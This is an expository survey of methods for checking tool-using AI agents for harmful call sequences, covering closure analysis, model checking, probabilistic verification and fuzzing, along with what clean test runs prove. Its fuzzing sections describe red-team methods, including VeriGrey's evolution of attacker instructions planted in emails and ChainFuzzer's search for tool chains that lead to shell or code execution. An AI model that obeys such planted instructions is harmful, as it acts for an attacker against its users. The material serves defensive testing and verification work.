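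Spera calculates that an update takes about |Δ| × (n + mk) steps instead of |V| × (n + mk), where |Δ| is the number of facts that the change affects directly. However, these figures are for what Spera calls the safe audit surface, a larger report that also ranks the capabilities the agent doesn't yet have by how much each would unlock. The ranking requires a separate closure for each candidate. A plain closure takes only about n + mk steps from scratch, so a developer who just wants to know whether a forbidden capability is reachable can recompute the closure whenever the registry changes.

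### When tools can take things away

Delete and rederive works when a developer removes a tool between two analyses, but not when an agent deletes a file or gives up a permission while working. In Spera's model, and in Babu and Iyer's, nothing the agent does can remove a capability. Babu and Iyer's registry includes tools named `delete_file` and `delete_event`, but calling them can't remove anything from the state.

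Some registries with deletions are still easy to analyse exactly. Bylander gave a polynomial-time algorithm for actions that each have a single effect, either adding or deleting one fact, and never require a fact to be false. A deletion then never makes another action possible, so the agent can do all its additions first and its deletions afterwards. The algorithm only has to avoid adding facts that the goal forbids and that no action can delete later. The ledger agent's actions meet both conditions.

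An analysis that ignores deletions can report false alarms once a single call both adds and deletes permissions. Suppose an agent has access to the payroll and can call `enable_sharing`, which lets it share files outside the company but permanently revokes its payroll access. Another tool, `share_payroll`, needs both permissions, so the agent can never call it successfully. The analysis keeps the payroll permission after `enable_sharing`, combines it with the new sharing permission and reports a leak that cannot happen.

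Budgets can cause the same error. An agent with 100 dollars can make either of two 60-dollar purchases but not both. If the analysis ignores that purchases use up money, the closure contains both, and the analyst gets a warning about a combination the agent can't afford.

Ignoring deletions can also hide a real violation, which is worse. For the ledger agent, the bad outcome is a missing file. If the analysis leaves out deletions, `ledger.txt` always exists and the agent passes the check, although two calls can destroy the file. The same happens if the harm is the agent having too little money left to pay for a backup.

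An analysis that ignores deletions can also miss a violation when a tool works only if something is absent. Suppose `export_customers` cannot run while an audit log is on, and `stop_logging` turns the log off. In the analysis, the log never turns off, so the export never happens, even though the real agent can call `stop_logging` and then `export_customers`.

An analyst can prevent these missed violations by giving every fact an opposite. Instead of deleting "log on", `stop_logging` adds "log off", and `export_customers` requires "log off". Running the script adds "ledger missing". A budget needs several such pairs, such as "at least 60 dollars left" and "less than 60 dollars left". All effects are now additions, so the closure algorithm works again, with at most twice as many facts.

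Once both "log on" and "log off" are in the closure, the algorithm treats them as true at the same time, which is impossible in reality. But the closure includes every fact that the real agent could make true, because it already contains the preconditions of every call the agent could make. The method is therefore *sound*, meaning that it never reports a system safe when the system's model allows a violation, and all its errors are false alarms. It is a form of abstraction, which replaces the original model with a simpler one.

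Removing the false alarms makes reachability hard to compute again, even if actions never delete facts. Bylander proved that reachability is NP-complete when actions only add facts but may require other facts to be false. In the proof, one action can mark a variable true only if it isn't marked false, and another can mark it false only if it isn't marked true, so each variable gets at most one value. The planner has to find values that satisfy a logical formula, which is an NP-complete problem.

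Real permission systems contain mutually exclusive choices. For example, a company may let an employee take the role of buyer or auditor but never both. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* that the safety problem for next-generation access control, a framework for deciding who may use what, is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm is much faster than brute force under further realistic assumptions, but it runs close to its worst case on real-world examples with mutually exclusive attributes.

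If the closure with opposites contains nothing forbidden, the analyst can stop. If it does, the analyst can retry the recorded chain of calls with the deletions included. For the payroll agent, the chain fails at `share_payroll` because `enable_sharing` has already revoked the access. With only two tools, the analyst can easily check that no other order works. In a large registry, a different chain might still reach the payroll, and ruling out every chain is the general problem that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete.

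## How far do model checkers get on agents?

A model checker can try to rule out every harmful chain of tool calls by visiting every reachable state. In recent checks on AI agents, one group checked graphs of 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second, and another searched 7.7 million states in 45 seconds. A survey, however, reports that verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions. These figures seem to conflict because each group left different things out of its model.

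### Visiting states one at a time

*Explicit-state search* treats every state separately. The program keeps a queue of states it still has to explore and a set of all the states it has found so far, called the visited set. It puts the starting state in both, then repeats four steps:

1. Take the first state from the queue.
2. Work out its successors, the states that a single allowed call leads to.
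3. Discard any successor that is already in the visited set.
4. Check each new state against the safety property. If the state violates it, stop and report the calls that led there. Otherwise, add the state to the queue and the visited set.

The search is complete when the queue is empty.

For the ledger agent, the queue starts with state A. The three calls from A lead to B, A and A. B is new and still contains `ledger.txt`, so the search adds it to the queue. The calls from B lead to B, B and C. C is new and has no `ledger.txt`, so the search stops after trying six calls. If the program records where each new state came from, it can trace the route back from C to B to A. This search is *breadth-first*, meaning it explores every state one call away before any state two calls away, so it finds a shortest route.

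The visited set can fill the computer's memory. With 30 independent yes/no tools, the 2³⁰ states take up 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. With 40 tools, each state needs 5 bytes and the set takes up about 5.5 terabytes. When states are large, the checker can save space by storing only a hash of each state, which is a short code computed from it. But two states can occasionally have the same hash, and then the search wrongly skips one of them.

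The search also runs out of time, because the program has to try every call in every state. For 40 independent tools, that makes about 44 trillion calls. At a million calls a second, the search takes about 17 months, compared with 13 days at a million states a second. Arguments make this much worse. If `write_file` accepts any text of 100 characters, the starting state alone has about 10¹⁹⁸ successors, so the search never gets past it.

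### Checking the order of events

Some requirements concern the order of events and not any single state. For example, an agent that has read the salary file must never send email afterwards. Analysts often write such requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. This one becomes

G(read salary file → G ¬send email)

where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

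The checker translates the opposite of the requirement into an *automaton*, a small machine that follows the agent's events and recognises violations. Here it needs three states: the agent hasn't read the file, has read it, or has sent an email after reading it. The checker then searches the reachable pairs of an agent state and an automaton state. If any pair contains the third automaton state, the agent can violate the requirement. For a requirement that something must eventually happen, the checker looks for a loop in which the agent could continue forever without it happening.

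Dantas and colleagues give the complexity of this check as |M| · 2^O(|φ|), where |M| is the number of states and transitions in the agent's model M, and |φ| is the length of the formula φ. O(|φ|) means at most a constant times |φ|, and 2^O(|φ|) is an upper bound on the automaton's size. The two factors are multiplied because any state of the agent can occur together with any state of the automaton.

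The formula usually adds less to the computation than the model does. The salary rule at most triples the number of states, whereas |M| already includes 1.1 trillion states for 40 independent tools. But joining many requirements into one formula can also cause a state explosion. Ten requirements with three automaton states each can produce a combined automaton with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. If all ten must hold, the analyst can get the same answer by checking them separately, which takes 30 automaton states in total.

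### Fixed workflows

Many developers limit the language model's choice of tools by using a framework, such as LangGraph or CrewAI, to lay out the agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a tool call or a person's approval, and each edge is an allowed move to another step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts these graphs from four frameworks and checks them without running the agent.

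In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Tests that use only urgent emails would all pass. The checker finds the node with no way out and reports the path that leads to it.

To check the order of steps, the program pairs nodes with automaton states, which gives at most |V| × |Q| pairs for a graph with |V| nodes and an automaton with |Q| states. Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows with 5 to 12 nodes, and no check needed more than 24 pairs. Even in one of these small workflows, the full search found a path that let the agent draft an email without the required human review, and none of ten random runs took that path.

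The 5,000 nodes come from a separate speed test on artificial graphs. It timed only checks of the graph's shape, such as finding dead ends, which took about 105 milliseconds on the largest graph. Checking the order of steps would also be easy at this size, since 5,000 nodes and a three-state automaton give at most 15,000 node-state pairs.

However, a node contains only a tool's name, not its effects. The ledger agent's graph has one node for the language model, with edges to and from `write_file` and `execute_command`. The graph includes the harmful sequence but doesn't distinguish it from harmless ones, because running `clean.sh` and listing the directory are both visits to the `execute_command` node. An analyst could forbid all commands after a write, but that would also block most useful work.

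The same simplification makes large registries look easy to check. If the 921-tool agent that Li and colleagues describe can call any tool at any time, its graph needs one node for the language model, 921 for the tools, and two for the start and end. The program could check the graph's shape in milliseconds, but the analyst would learn only that any tool can follow any other.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the language model's behaviour instead. It uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that each step of a workflow gets what it needs from earlier steps. The proof assumes that the model can produce the right result whenever a step's inputs are right. Workflows that passed the check did 11.94% better on average than those that failed, so it is useful, but it can't rule out harm from a step that goes wrong.

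### Groups of agents

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) ran much larger searches in *TraceFix*. They studied groups of three to seven agents that work at the same time, send each other messages and share resources. A *lock* lets only one agent use a resource at a time. The main danger is a *deadlock*, in which agents wait for one another forever.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 first writes a short program for each agent's part in the coordination. The model checker TLC then runs a breadth-first search of everything these programs could do together. A state records how far each agent has got, which messages are waiting and which agent holds each lock. If TLC finds a violation, the language model gets the steps that led to it and repairs the programs.

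In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. The data analyst stopped work after answering one request from each researcher. When the reviewer asked for a revision, a researcher sent the analyst another request and waited forever for a reply, which eventually blocked the editor too. TLC found a 97-step path to this deadlock. After two repairs, TLC searched all 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

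Xia and colleagues tried 48 tasks, and the final models had between 30 and 7.7 million states. Every final search took less than 60 seconds with 4 gigabytes of memory and 12 parallel processes, and at least half took about a second or less.

Even so, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents. In the simplest tasks, agents share locks and send no messages.

| Agents | Locks | States |
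|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 525 |
| 5 | 5 | about 33,000 |
| 7 | 7 | about 2.1 million |

Each additional agent, with its lock, multiplies the number of states by about eight. If that growth continued, ten agents would have about 1.1 billion states. One of the seven-agent searches took 57 seconds. At that speed, a ten-agent search would take about eight hours and a twelve-agent search would take three weeks.

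Xia and colleagues write that search time does not track the number of states. Their results suggest otherwise for large models, since the three slowest searches were all among the five tasks with more than a million states.

The 60-second figure also excludes searches that never finished. TLC ran out of time in five of the 29 attempts that needed repair. Xia and colleagues dealt with these by simplifying how agents retry failed work or by lowering the limit on waiting messages. In a separate test, one manufacturing task hadn't finished after 300 seconds at any of three message limits. They acknowledge that simplifying a model to avoid a timeout can remove behaviour the task was meant to include.

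The number of tools doesn't affect any of these results, including the state counts, because TLC doesn't use the list of tools that an agent's description can include. TLC can prove that two agents never hold the lock on a file at the same time, but it can't prove that neither agent deletes the file.

Real agents can also depart from the model. They receive the verified programs as instructions, and the software that runs them doesn't enforce the order of the steps. Across 15 tasks, 14.1% of runs with verified programs still ended in a deadlock or an endless loop, compared with 31.1% of runs with unverified programs.

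### Uncertain facts

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when nobody is certain which files are sensitive. The system it describes examines an agent's past calls and its proposed next one. It still runs into exponential growth, even though it doesn't search possible futures.

In one example, an agent uses a tool to remove private data from `a.txt`, combines the result with `b.txt` and is about to send the combined file outside the company. A classifier gives `a.txt` a 90% chance of being sensitive and `b.txt` a 20% chance. The tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, `a.txt` contributes a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272, or 27.2%.

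The events may not be independent, though. In the worst case, the tool fails only when `a.txt` is sensitive and `b.txt` isn't, so the risks add up to 10% + 20% = 30%. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would wrongly allow this email if it assumed independence.

To find the worst case exactly, a computer has to consider a probability for every combination of true and false facts. The example has six facts (the three uncertain ones, and whether each of three later files is sensitive), so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. With 40 facts there are 1.1 trillion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues excluded agent tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules so that they could have exact answers for comparison.

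The faster method keeps only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. For n facts, this takes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 numbers, or 28 for six facts and 861 for 40. The method is sound, meaning it never underestimates the worst-case risk, but it may overestimate it. It averaged 221 and 303 milliseconds on two sets of agent tasks, and about 1.9 seconds on a set of larger problems from cryptographic software.

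Solver time grows polynomially as an agent's record of calls gets longer, so checking each call before it runs can eventually become too slow. Long records can also make the risk estimate too high to be useful, which a faster computer can't fix. Suppose an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being sensitive. If the files are independent, the merged file has a 63% chance of being sensitive. If nothing is known about how the chances are related, the worst case is 100%, because there might always be exactly one sensitive file, with each file equally likely to be the one. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that their risk estimate can drift up to 100% in this way on long runs, even when every initial probability is tiny. The estimate would still be sound, but a system that relied on it would block everything.

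### Why the figures don't conflict

The fast results come from models in which somebody had already simplified the tools.

| Study | What the model keeps | What happens to tools | Largest reported size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier and colleagues | position in a fixed workflow | names only | 5,000 nodes | about 0.1 seconds |
| Xia and colleagues | agents' progress, messages and locks | ignored | 7.7 million states | 45 seconds |
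| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | facts about one record of calls | one fixed rule per command | 12 input facts and rules in the agent tasks | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average |

Dantas and colleagues call state-space scalability "the binding constraint" on model checking. They contrast the plans of 5 to 30 actions that current systems handle with software engineering tasks of 100 actions or more. For the 5 to 30 range, they cite Ramani and colleagues and three other systems. AgentSpec checks each action against a set of rules while the agent runs. Agent-C steers the language model towards tool calls that obey the rules. VerifyLLM examines a household robot's plan through a sliding window, which worked best at five actions. None of these three systems searches every state the agent could reach, so the lengths of their plans can't show where such a search becomes impossible.

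Ramani and colleagues had trouble with translating plans for the model checker, not with the number of states. When GPT-5 did the translation, 6.87% of the plans produced no usable verdict, and the model checker's verdicts on the rest were correct 95.89% of the time. GPT-5's own verdicts, made without a model checker, were correct 99.59% of the time.

Dantas and colleagues also report that none of their 38 studies shows model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. This is good evidence that researchers haven't demonstrated it, but it doesn't show at what point a checker would fail.

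None of these experiments adds tools until the checker runs out of time or memory. The limit for large tool registries is therefore inferred from the counts of reachable states, Bylander's proof that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, and explosions seen in other systems, such as the eightfold growth per agent in TraceFix. To measure the limit, researchers would have to model what each tool changes, add tools a few at a time and record the number of states. They probably wouldn't find a single limit, since 40 tools can have 41 reachable states or 1.1 trillion.

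### What an unfinished search proves

A breadth-first search that hits a limit can still prove that the model has no violation within d calls of the start, provided it has explored every state in that range and found none. With 40 independent tools, a search running at a million states a second can complete d = 11 within an hour. By then it has covered about 3.5 billion states, which is only 0.3% of the total but includes every combination of up to 11 tools.

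If time runs out while the search is checking states 12 calls away, the guarantee covers only 11 calls. A *depth-first* search, which follows one chain as far as it can before trying another, may run out of time before it has checked all the short chains. It then proves only that the states it visited are safe.

Violations can also take many steps to reach. The deadlock among the agents writing the survey paper was 97 steps in, so a breadth-first search limited to 50 steps would have missed it.

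*Bounded model checking* looks for violations of a given length without storing a set of visited states. For k calls and a safety property, Ramani and colleagues' general formula amounts to

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(s₀, …, sₖ)

Here s₀ to sₖ are the states before the first call and after each of the k calls. Init requires s₀ to be a starting state, each Trans requires some call to lead from one state to the next, and Bad requires the sequence to violate the property. A program called a SAT solver looks for states that make the whole formula true. For the ledger agent, it finds none when k = 1, but when k = 2 it finds A, B and C, the route to the deleted ledger. The formula grows only in proportion to k, but solving it can take exponential time.

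A search with a depth limit gives a full proof if every reachable state lies within that limit. The limit must be at least two calls for the ledger agent, 40 for the 40 independent tools, and about a trillion for the 40 on/off settings that depend on one another. With N possible states, a limit of N − 1 calls is always enough, because the shortest route to a state never visits any state twice.

Some registries have a much lower limit on search depth. If tools take no arguments and only add facts, running the same tool twice never helps, so the number of tools is a sufficient limit. For a fixed plan, its length is enough. A breadth-first search can also find the limit itself, because once the states at some depth lead to no new states, it has visited every reachable state.

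Sometimes checking a single call is enough, provided that the analyst checks it from every possible good state, not just the starting one. If the starting state is good and no call leads from a good state to a bad one, no sequence of calls can reach a bad state. An agent with only `write_file` passes this test because the tool never changes an existing file. An agent with only `execute_command` fails it, even though it can never delete the ledger. The test includes states this agent can't reach, such as one where `clean.sh` already exists, and running that script would delete the ledger.

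TraceFix has a different kind of limit, normally three waiting messages in each channel between two agents. According to Xia and colleagues, TLC reports a violation if a channel ever exceeds its limit. A search that finishes without a violation therefore proves that no channel ever needs more room, so a higher limit can't reveal anything new. This fits their test of five tasks at limits of three, five and seven. Four tasks passed at every limit, and the fifth, the manufacturing task, always ran out of time. But they also used lower limits to rescue searches that had timed out, which is harder to reconcile with this rule because a lower limit should only make a search fail sooner. The number of agents is also fixed in each model, so a complete search with seven agents proves nothing about eight.

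## Why do fuzzing runs end before they cover the tool combinations?

Fuzzing needs no formal model of the tools, but a single agent run can take half a minute and cost money. A registry of 22 tools has 175,560 possible sequences of four different tools. Existing fuzzers for agents therefore test tools one at a time or try only a small selection of sequences.

### The fuzzing loop and coverage feedback

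A typical fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called *seeds*, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a seed.
2. Change it slightly, for example by replacing a character.
3. Run the program on the new input and watch for a failure.
4. If the input made the program run code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the seeds.

Step 4 is *coverage feedback*, which lets the fuzzer satisfy a series of conditions one at a time. Suppose a program crashes only when its input starts with `PAY!`, and it checks the four characters one after another. With 95 printable characters, a random four-character guess is right about once in 95⁴ ≈ 81 million tries. With coverage feedback, a correct first character makes the program run new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and moves on to the second character. If it changes only the character being checked, it needs about 4 × 95 = 380 tries on average.

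Code coverage is a poor guide to the order of tool calls. Suppose a fuzzer makes the ledger agent run `sh clean.sh` before the script exists, so the call fails, and then write the script. Those two calls run nearly all the code in both tools. Writing the script first and then running it deletes the ledger but reaches hardly any new code, so coverage feedback can't steer the fuzzer towards that order.

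In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap on a chess program. In two hours, AFL++, a popular conventional fuzzer, and two other fuzzers each found fewer than 1,000 distinct board positions. A fuzzer that tracked the positions themselves found more than 100,000. AFL++ still covered slightly more of the program's code, because it mostly exercised the parts that reject illegal moves. This was one ordinary program, not an agent, but an agent's tools also have rules about which calls are valid at which point.

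### What changes when a language model chooses the calls

Code coverage is even less informative for an agent. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, point out that the program around the model runs the same code whether the agent reads a file or overwrites one. The choice happens inside the neural network, which has no branches for a fuzzer to count.

The tester also loses control over the sequence of tool calls. A conventional fuzzer decides exactly what the program receives, but someone testing an agent can only write a prompt and see which tools the model calls. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a step-by-step request for each of 200 tool chains, then ran each request ten times. The agent followed the intended chain in only 27.05% of runs, and only 9.5% of the requests worked five times in a row.

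A harmless result may mean that the chain is safe, or that the agent skipped a step, used the wrong file name or chose a different tool. The tester has to read the record of calls to find out, then change the prompt and try again. Even a prompt that has worked once may produce a different sequence of calls next time.

Each run is also slow, since a run with four tool calls usually needs about five model outputs. The tester then has to undo whatever the tools did. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, in a fresh container each time because the agent can drastically change its environment.

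### A day's budget

If ten copies of an agent run in parallel and each run takes 30 seconds, they complete 28,800 runs a day. With 22 tools, there are 22 × 21 × 20 × 19 = 175,560 sequences of four different tools, so trying each one once takes about six days.

| Test plan | Runs | Time at 28,800 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 tools, four calls, one run each | 175,560 | 6 days |
| The same, ten runs each | 1,755,600 | 61 days |
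| 22 tools, five calls, one run each | 3,160,080 | 110 days |
| 120 tools, four calls, one run each | 197,149,680 | 19 years |
| 22 tools, four calls, ten possible arguments per call | 1,755,600,000 | 167 years |

These times assume the agent always follows the intended sequence. If it did so 27% of the time, each sequence would need about 3.7 attempts on average, and the first plan would take 23 days instead of six. The table also leaves out sequences that use the same tool twice, such as writing two files and then running one of them.

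More machines would help only by a constant factor. A hundred times as many workers could finish the 19-year plan in about ten weeks, but adding one more call to each sequence would multiply the work by 116.

A tester can save much more time by calling the tools directly, without a language model. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, report a median of 43 to 46 calls a second this way. At 43 calls a second, one worker could run the 175,560 sequences in about four and a half hours, ignoring the time to reset the tools. With ten possible arguments per call, ten workers would need about six months.

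Direct calls show what the tools can do in a given order, which matches the pessimistic assumption that the agent might make any call at any time. However, they don't show whether an agent would ever choose that order. The fuzzer also needs compatible arguments, since arguments in later calls often have to match something an earlier call returned.

### Testing one tool at a time

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) reports running American Fuzzy Lop, the predecessor of AFL++, for several hours without getting a realistic example. Changing characters at random mostly produces text that no user would type.

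One fuzzing system looks for tools with misleading or incomplete documentation. To find crashes, it generates arguments and calls the tool directly until a call crashes. A language model then writes a plausible user request that would lead the agent to use those arguments. This method found 41 distinct errors in a collection of public and purpose-built tools, using 3,297 prompts. A language model that wrote test prompts straight from the documentation needed 28,824 prompts to find 38.

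To find wrong answers, the system sends the agent several wordings of the same question. It flags the question if the agent's arguments and the tool's results vary between wordings and a language model also rates the answers as implausible. In one case, an agent searching for cancer papers from 2020 added "2020" to its search terms and got a paper from 2024, because the tool's documentation didn't cover searching by date.

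Milev and colleagues used 2,521 prompts for this second test and checked the results by hand. Of the 1,156 prompts the system flagged, 534 (46%) were false alarms. Someone therefore has to review the findings, and the count of runs doesn't include that time. The researchers tested tools individually and suggest testing several together as future work.

Ananto and colleagues also test tools separately, but they look for security flaws. A language model reads each tool's description, selects suitable checks from a library of 74 and writes starting inputs. For example, if the description says the tool can access only files in one folder, a check detects whether it opens a file outside that folder. The fuzzer then runs without the language model and uses code coverage as feedback.

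The study limited fuzzing to 60 seconds per tool. Of the 3,405 tools in its 273 servers, about 1,500 ran. Manual checks confirmed 253 bugs, 231 of which appeared within the 60-second limit. The other 22 came from 24-hour runs on 34 of the servers, and all appeared within 70 minutes.

Fuzzing for longer would therefore find few extra bugs in most individual tools. Ananto and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting a tool to do its normal work. Other analysers reported problems in some servers where the fuzzer found none. About 63% of those servers failed to start, hung or rejected every input before their main code ran. One server had 123 tools, but only one ever succeeded because the rest needed a login.

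Luck also affects which bugs a run finds. Three runs with the same settings found 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Although the totals were similar, each run missed bugs that another run found within the same time limit.

The low benefit of extra time when fuzzing single tools doesn't extend to sequences of calls. One call may create a record that a second changes and a third deletes, and a bug may appear only when the calls run in that order. Ananto and colleagues write that finding useful sequences "across large tool collections remains an open problem". At one minute per tool, testing the 921 tools of Alibaba Cloud's Security Center agent would take 15 hours on one machine. Testing every ordered pair for one minute each would take 588 days, and every ordered group of three would take about 1,480 years.

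### Using the sequence of calls as feedback

Zhang and colleagues replace code coverage with a record of which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. They test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email. During a test, the fuzzer varies the planted text but not the user's request.

The fuzzer keeps a text as a seed if it leads to a sequence of tool calls not seen before. Each seed gets one variation for calling a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another and one for a new sequence overall. A text that gets the agent to search for a file but not to send it can therefore still be useful, because a variation may get the agent to send it.

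Zhang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, travel, banking and messaging accounts. With GPT-4.1 as the model, the agent carried out 70.7% of the planted tasks at least once. Without the feedback, this fell to 59.6%. The difference was largest for the hardest tasks, where the feedback raised the rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. They explain that the feedback favours texts that lead to long sequences, which hard tasks often require.

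Each test stopped after 100 runs of the agent, or earlier if every planted task had succeeded. A test had 8.7 planted tasks on average, which left 11 or 12 runs for each task. The limit for Gemini CLI was 50 runs because each run used more tools and more model calls, which made a higher limit too expensive.

A hundred four-call runs can't cover even the pairs of tools in a modest registry. With 22 tools, there are 462 ordered pairs of different tools. Each run contains three consecutive pairs, so the hundred runs cover at most 300. Feedback can make better use of those runs, but it provides no information about pairs that never occur.

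Including the arguments in the record also creates a problem, because two runs that send slightly different emails can count as different sequences even though nothing important has changed. But if the fuzzer ignored them, it couldn't distinguish sequences that differ only in their arguments. Xavier and colleagues' workflow graphs have the same limitation because they contain only tool names.

### Choosing the chains in advance

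Wu and colleagues choose which sequences to test before they run the agent. They start at the end of the chain, with tools that can pass their input to a risky operation: running a shell command, running program code, contacting a web address, querying a database or filling in a template. Of the 998 tools in their 20 open-source agent applications, 199 could do at least one of these things.

An analysis of the tools' code and interfaces then works backwards to find earlier tools that could supply the input, either directly or through a saved file or database record. Finally, a language model discards chains that no realistic task would need. This left 2,388 candidate chains, about 119 per application.

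For each chain, a language model writes a prompt and the agent runs it. If the agent departs from the chain, the model compares the record of calls with the intended sequence and repairs the faulty part of the prompt, for example by adding a missing step that creates a file. Each chain has a fixed limit on repairs, tool calls or running time. Wu and colleagues accept a prompt once it has worked five times in a row.

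In total, 2,213 prompts met this standard, leaving about 7% of the candidate chains without a reliable prompt. In the sample of 200 chains, the repairs raised the share of runs that followed the intended chain from 27.05% to 95.45%.

The next stage checks whether harmful input can travel along the chain to the risky operation. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so a fuzzer that tests tools one at a time would have missed them. Without the step that finds chains, the system found only 63.

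The study took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens, or about 100 seconds, 99 tool calls and 51,000 tokens per candidate chain. The average application had 50 tools, which can form 5,527,200 sequences of four different tools. At the same rate per sequence, testing them all would take about 18 years and 280 billion tokens for a single application.

The selection makes the work feasible, but nobody knows how many dangerous chains it leaves out. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the selected chains by hand and found 183 completely correct. Few of the selected chains were therefore spurious, but checking them can't show how many dangerous chains were missed. The search also covers only five kinds of risky operation. Sending customers' traffic to an unreviewed version of a program, as in Zhu and Wang's example, needn't involve any of them.

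| Study | What it tests | Limit or amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Milev and colleagues | one tool at a time | 3,297 prompts for crashes, 2,521 for wrong answers |
| Ananto and colleagues | one tool at a time | 60 seconds per tool, plus 24 hours for each of 34 servers |
| Zhang and colleagues | sequences that result from planted instructions | 100 agent runs per user task on AgentDojo, 50 per test on Gemini CLI |
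| Wu and colleagues | selected chains that end in a risky operation | fixed limits per chain; 68 hours and 120.8 million tokens used in total |

The amounts aren't directly comparable, because a prompt, a second of direct tool calls and a complete agent run involve very different work. None of these studies tried every sequence of even a few calls.

### Measuring what existing safety tests miss

Many developers test agents on safety benchmarks, which are fixed collections of scenarios. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, developed a way to estimate what a benchmark leaves out. It has four steps:

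1. For each benchmark scenario, a language model writes a short rule that would prevent the agent's unsafe behaviour.
2. The researchers select a small set of these rules that makes the agent safe in all the scenarios.
3. A language model thinks of ways in which sequences of tool calls could go wrong and turns them into new scenarios.
4. The agent tries the new scenarios while the researchers add the rules to its instructions one at a time.

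The *uncovered rate* is the share of new scenarios in which the agent still behaves unsafely with every rule added. The reasoning is that if rules good enough for the whole benchmark don't prevent a failure, the benchmark probably didn't test for it.

In one such scenario, a user asks an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent answers the right email but takes the link from a different, possibly malicious one. Each call looks reasonable on its own, but the mistake is in the data the agent passes from one call to the next.

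Chen and colleagues applied the method to three benchmarks with four groups of tools each, such as email or health tools. They generated 500 scenarios per group, 20 for each of 25 patterns. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the uncovered rate ranged from 12.8% to 78.0%. In another test on five groups of tools, GPT-5 had the lowest rates, between 6.6% and 13.4%.

The rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. For the email tools, it was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with GPT-5 on the same benchmark. A stronger model can apply a rule to a situation that whoever wrote it didn't foresee, while a weaker one may ignore a rule even when it covers the situation. The judge also affects the rate, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 56.4% to 45.8% when GPT-4.1 decided which behaviour was unsafe.

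Chen and colleagues also found that the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off as they used more scenarios, up to 100, which they interpret as diminishing returns. But the rate is a share of the scenarios, so the number of failures can keep growing after the rate levels off. If the rate stays at 50% as the scenarios increase from 50 to 100, uncovered failures double from 25 to 50. Some of these may be variations on the same problem, but a constant rate doesn't show that the search has found most of the problems.

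The method provides direct evidence that an agent can pass an existing set of tests and still fail in other ways with the same tools. It can't establish how many other ways there are, because a language model proposes the new scenarios and may miss whole categories. Twenty-five patterns are also very few compared with the number of possible sequences.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose an agent completes N test runs without a failure. If each run has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, a tester can set the chance to 5%:

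(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If N runs produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996.

After 100 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. After a day of 28,800 clean runs, it is about 0.01%, or one failure in 9,600 runs. At that rate, a company's agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail about once a day.

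A low overall failure rate can also hide a sequence that always fails. Suppose exactly one of the 175,560 four-call sequences is harmful, and each run follows a sequence chosen at random. A day of testing then has an 85% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of finding it, the tester needs about 526,000 runs, which take 18 days. Testing every sequence in order takes only six days, because no sequence is repeated.

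The 3/N limit depends on the runs being independent. If a tester runs ten prompts ten times each, the 100 results provide much more evidence about those ten prompts than about other prompts. A fuzzer that builds each input from earlier ones doesn't produce independent runs either. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. If the test checks only whether the ledger still exists, it won't detect that the agent has emailed a copy to a stranger.

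*STADS* (2018) offers another way to judge a fuzzing run that has found no failures, by estimating the probability that the next input will make the program follow a new path. This probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose a new vulnerability. In one example with ordinary software, it was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ after 100 hours. For an agent, with call sequences as the paths, the limit would be about 50% if half of its runs were still producing new sequences after 100 runs.

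Both limits apply only to inputs the tester's method can produce. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the flaw, and its estimate won't cover that case however long it runs. For an agent, the missing event might be a colleague editing a file between two calls, or someone logging in so that a tool starts working.

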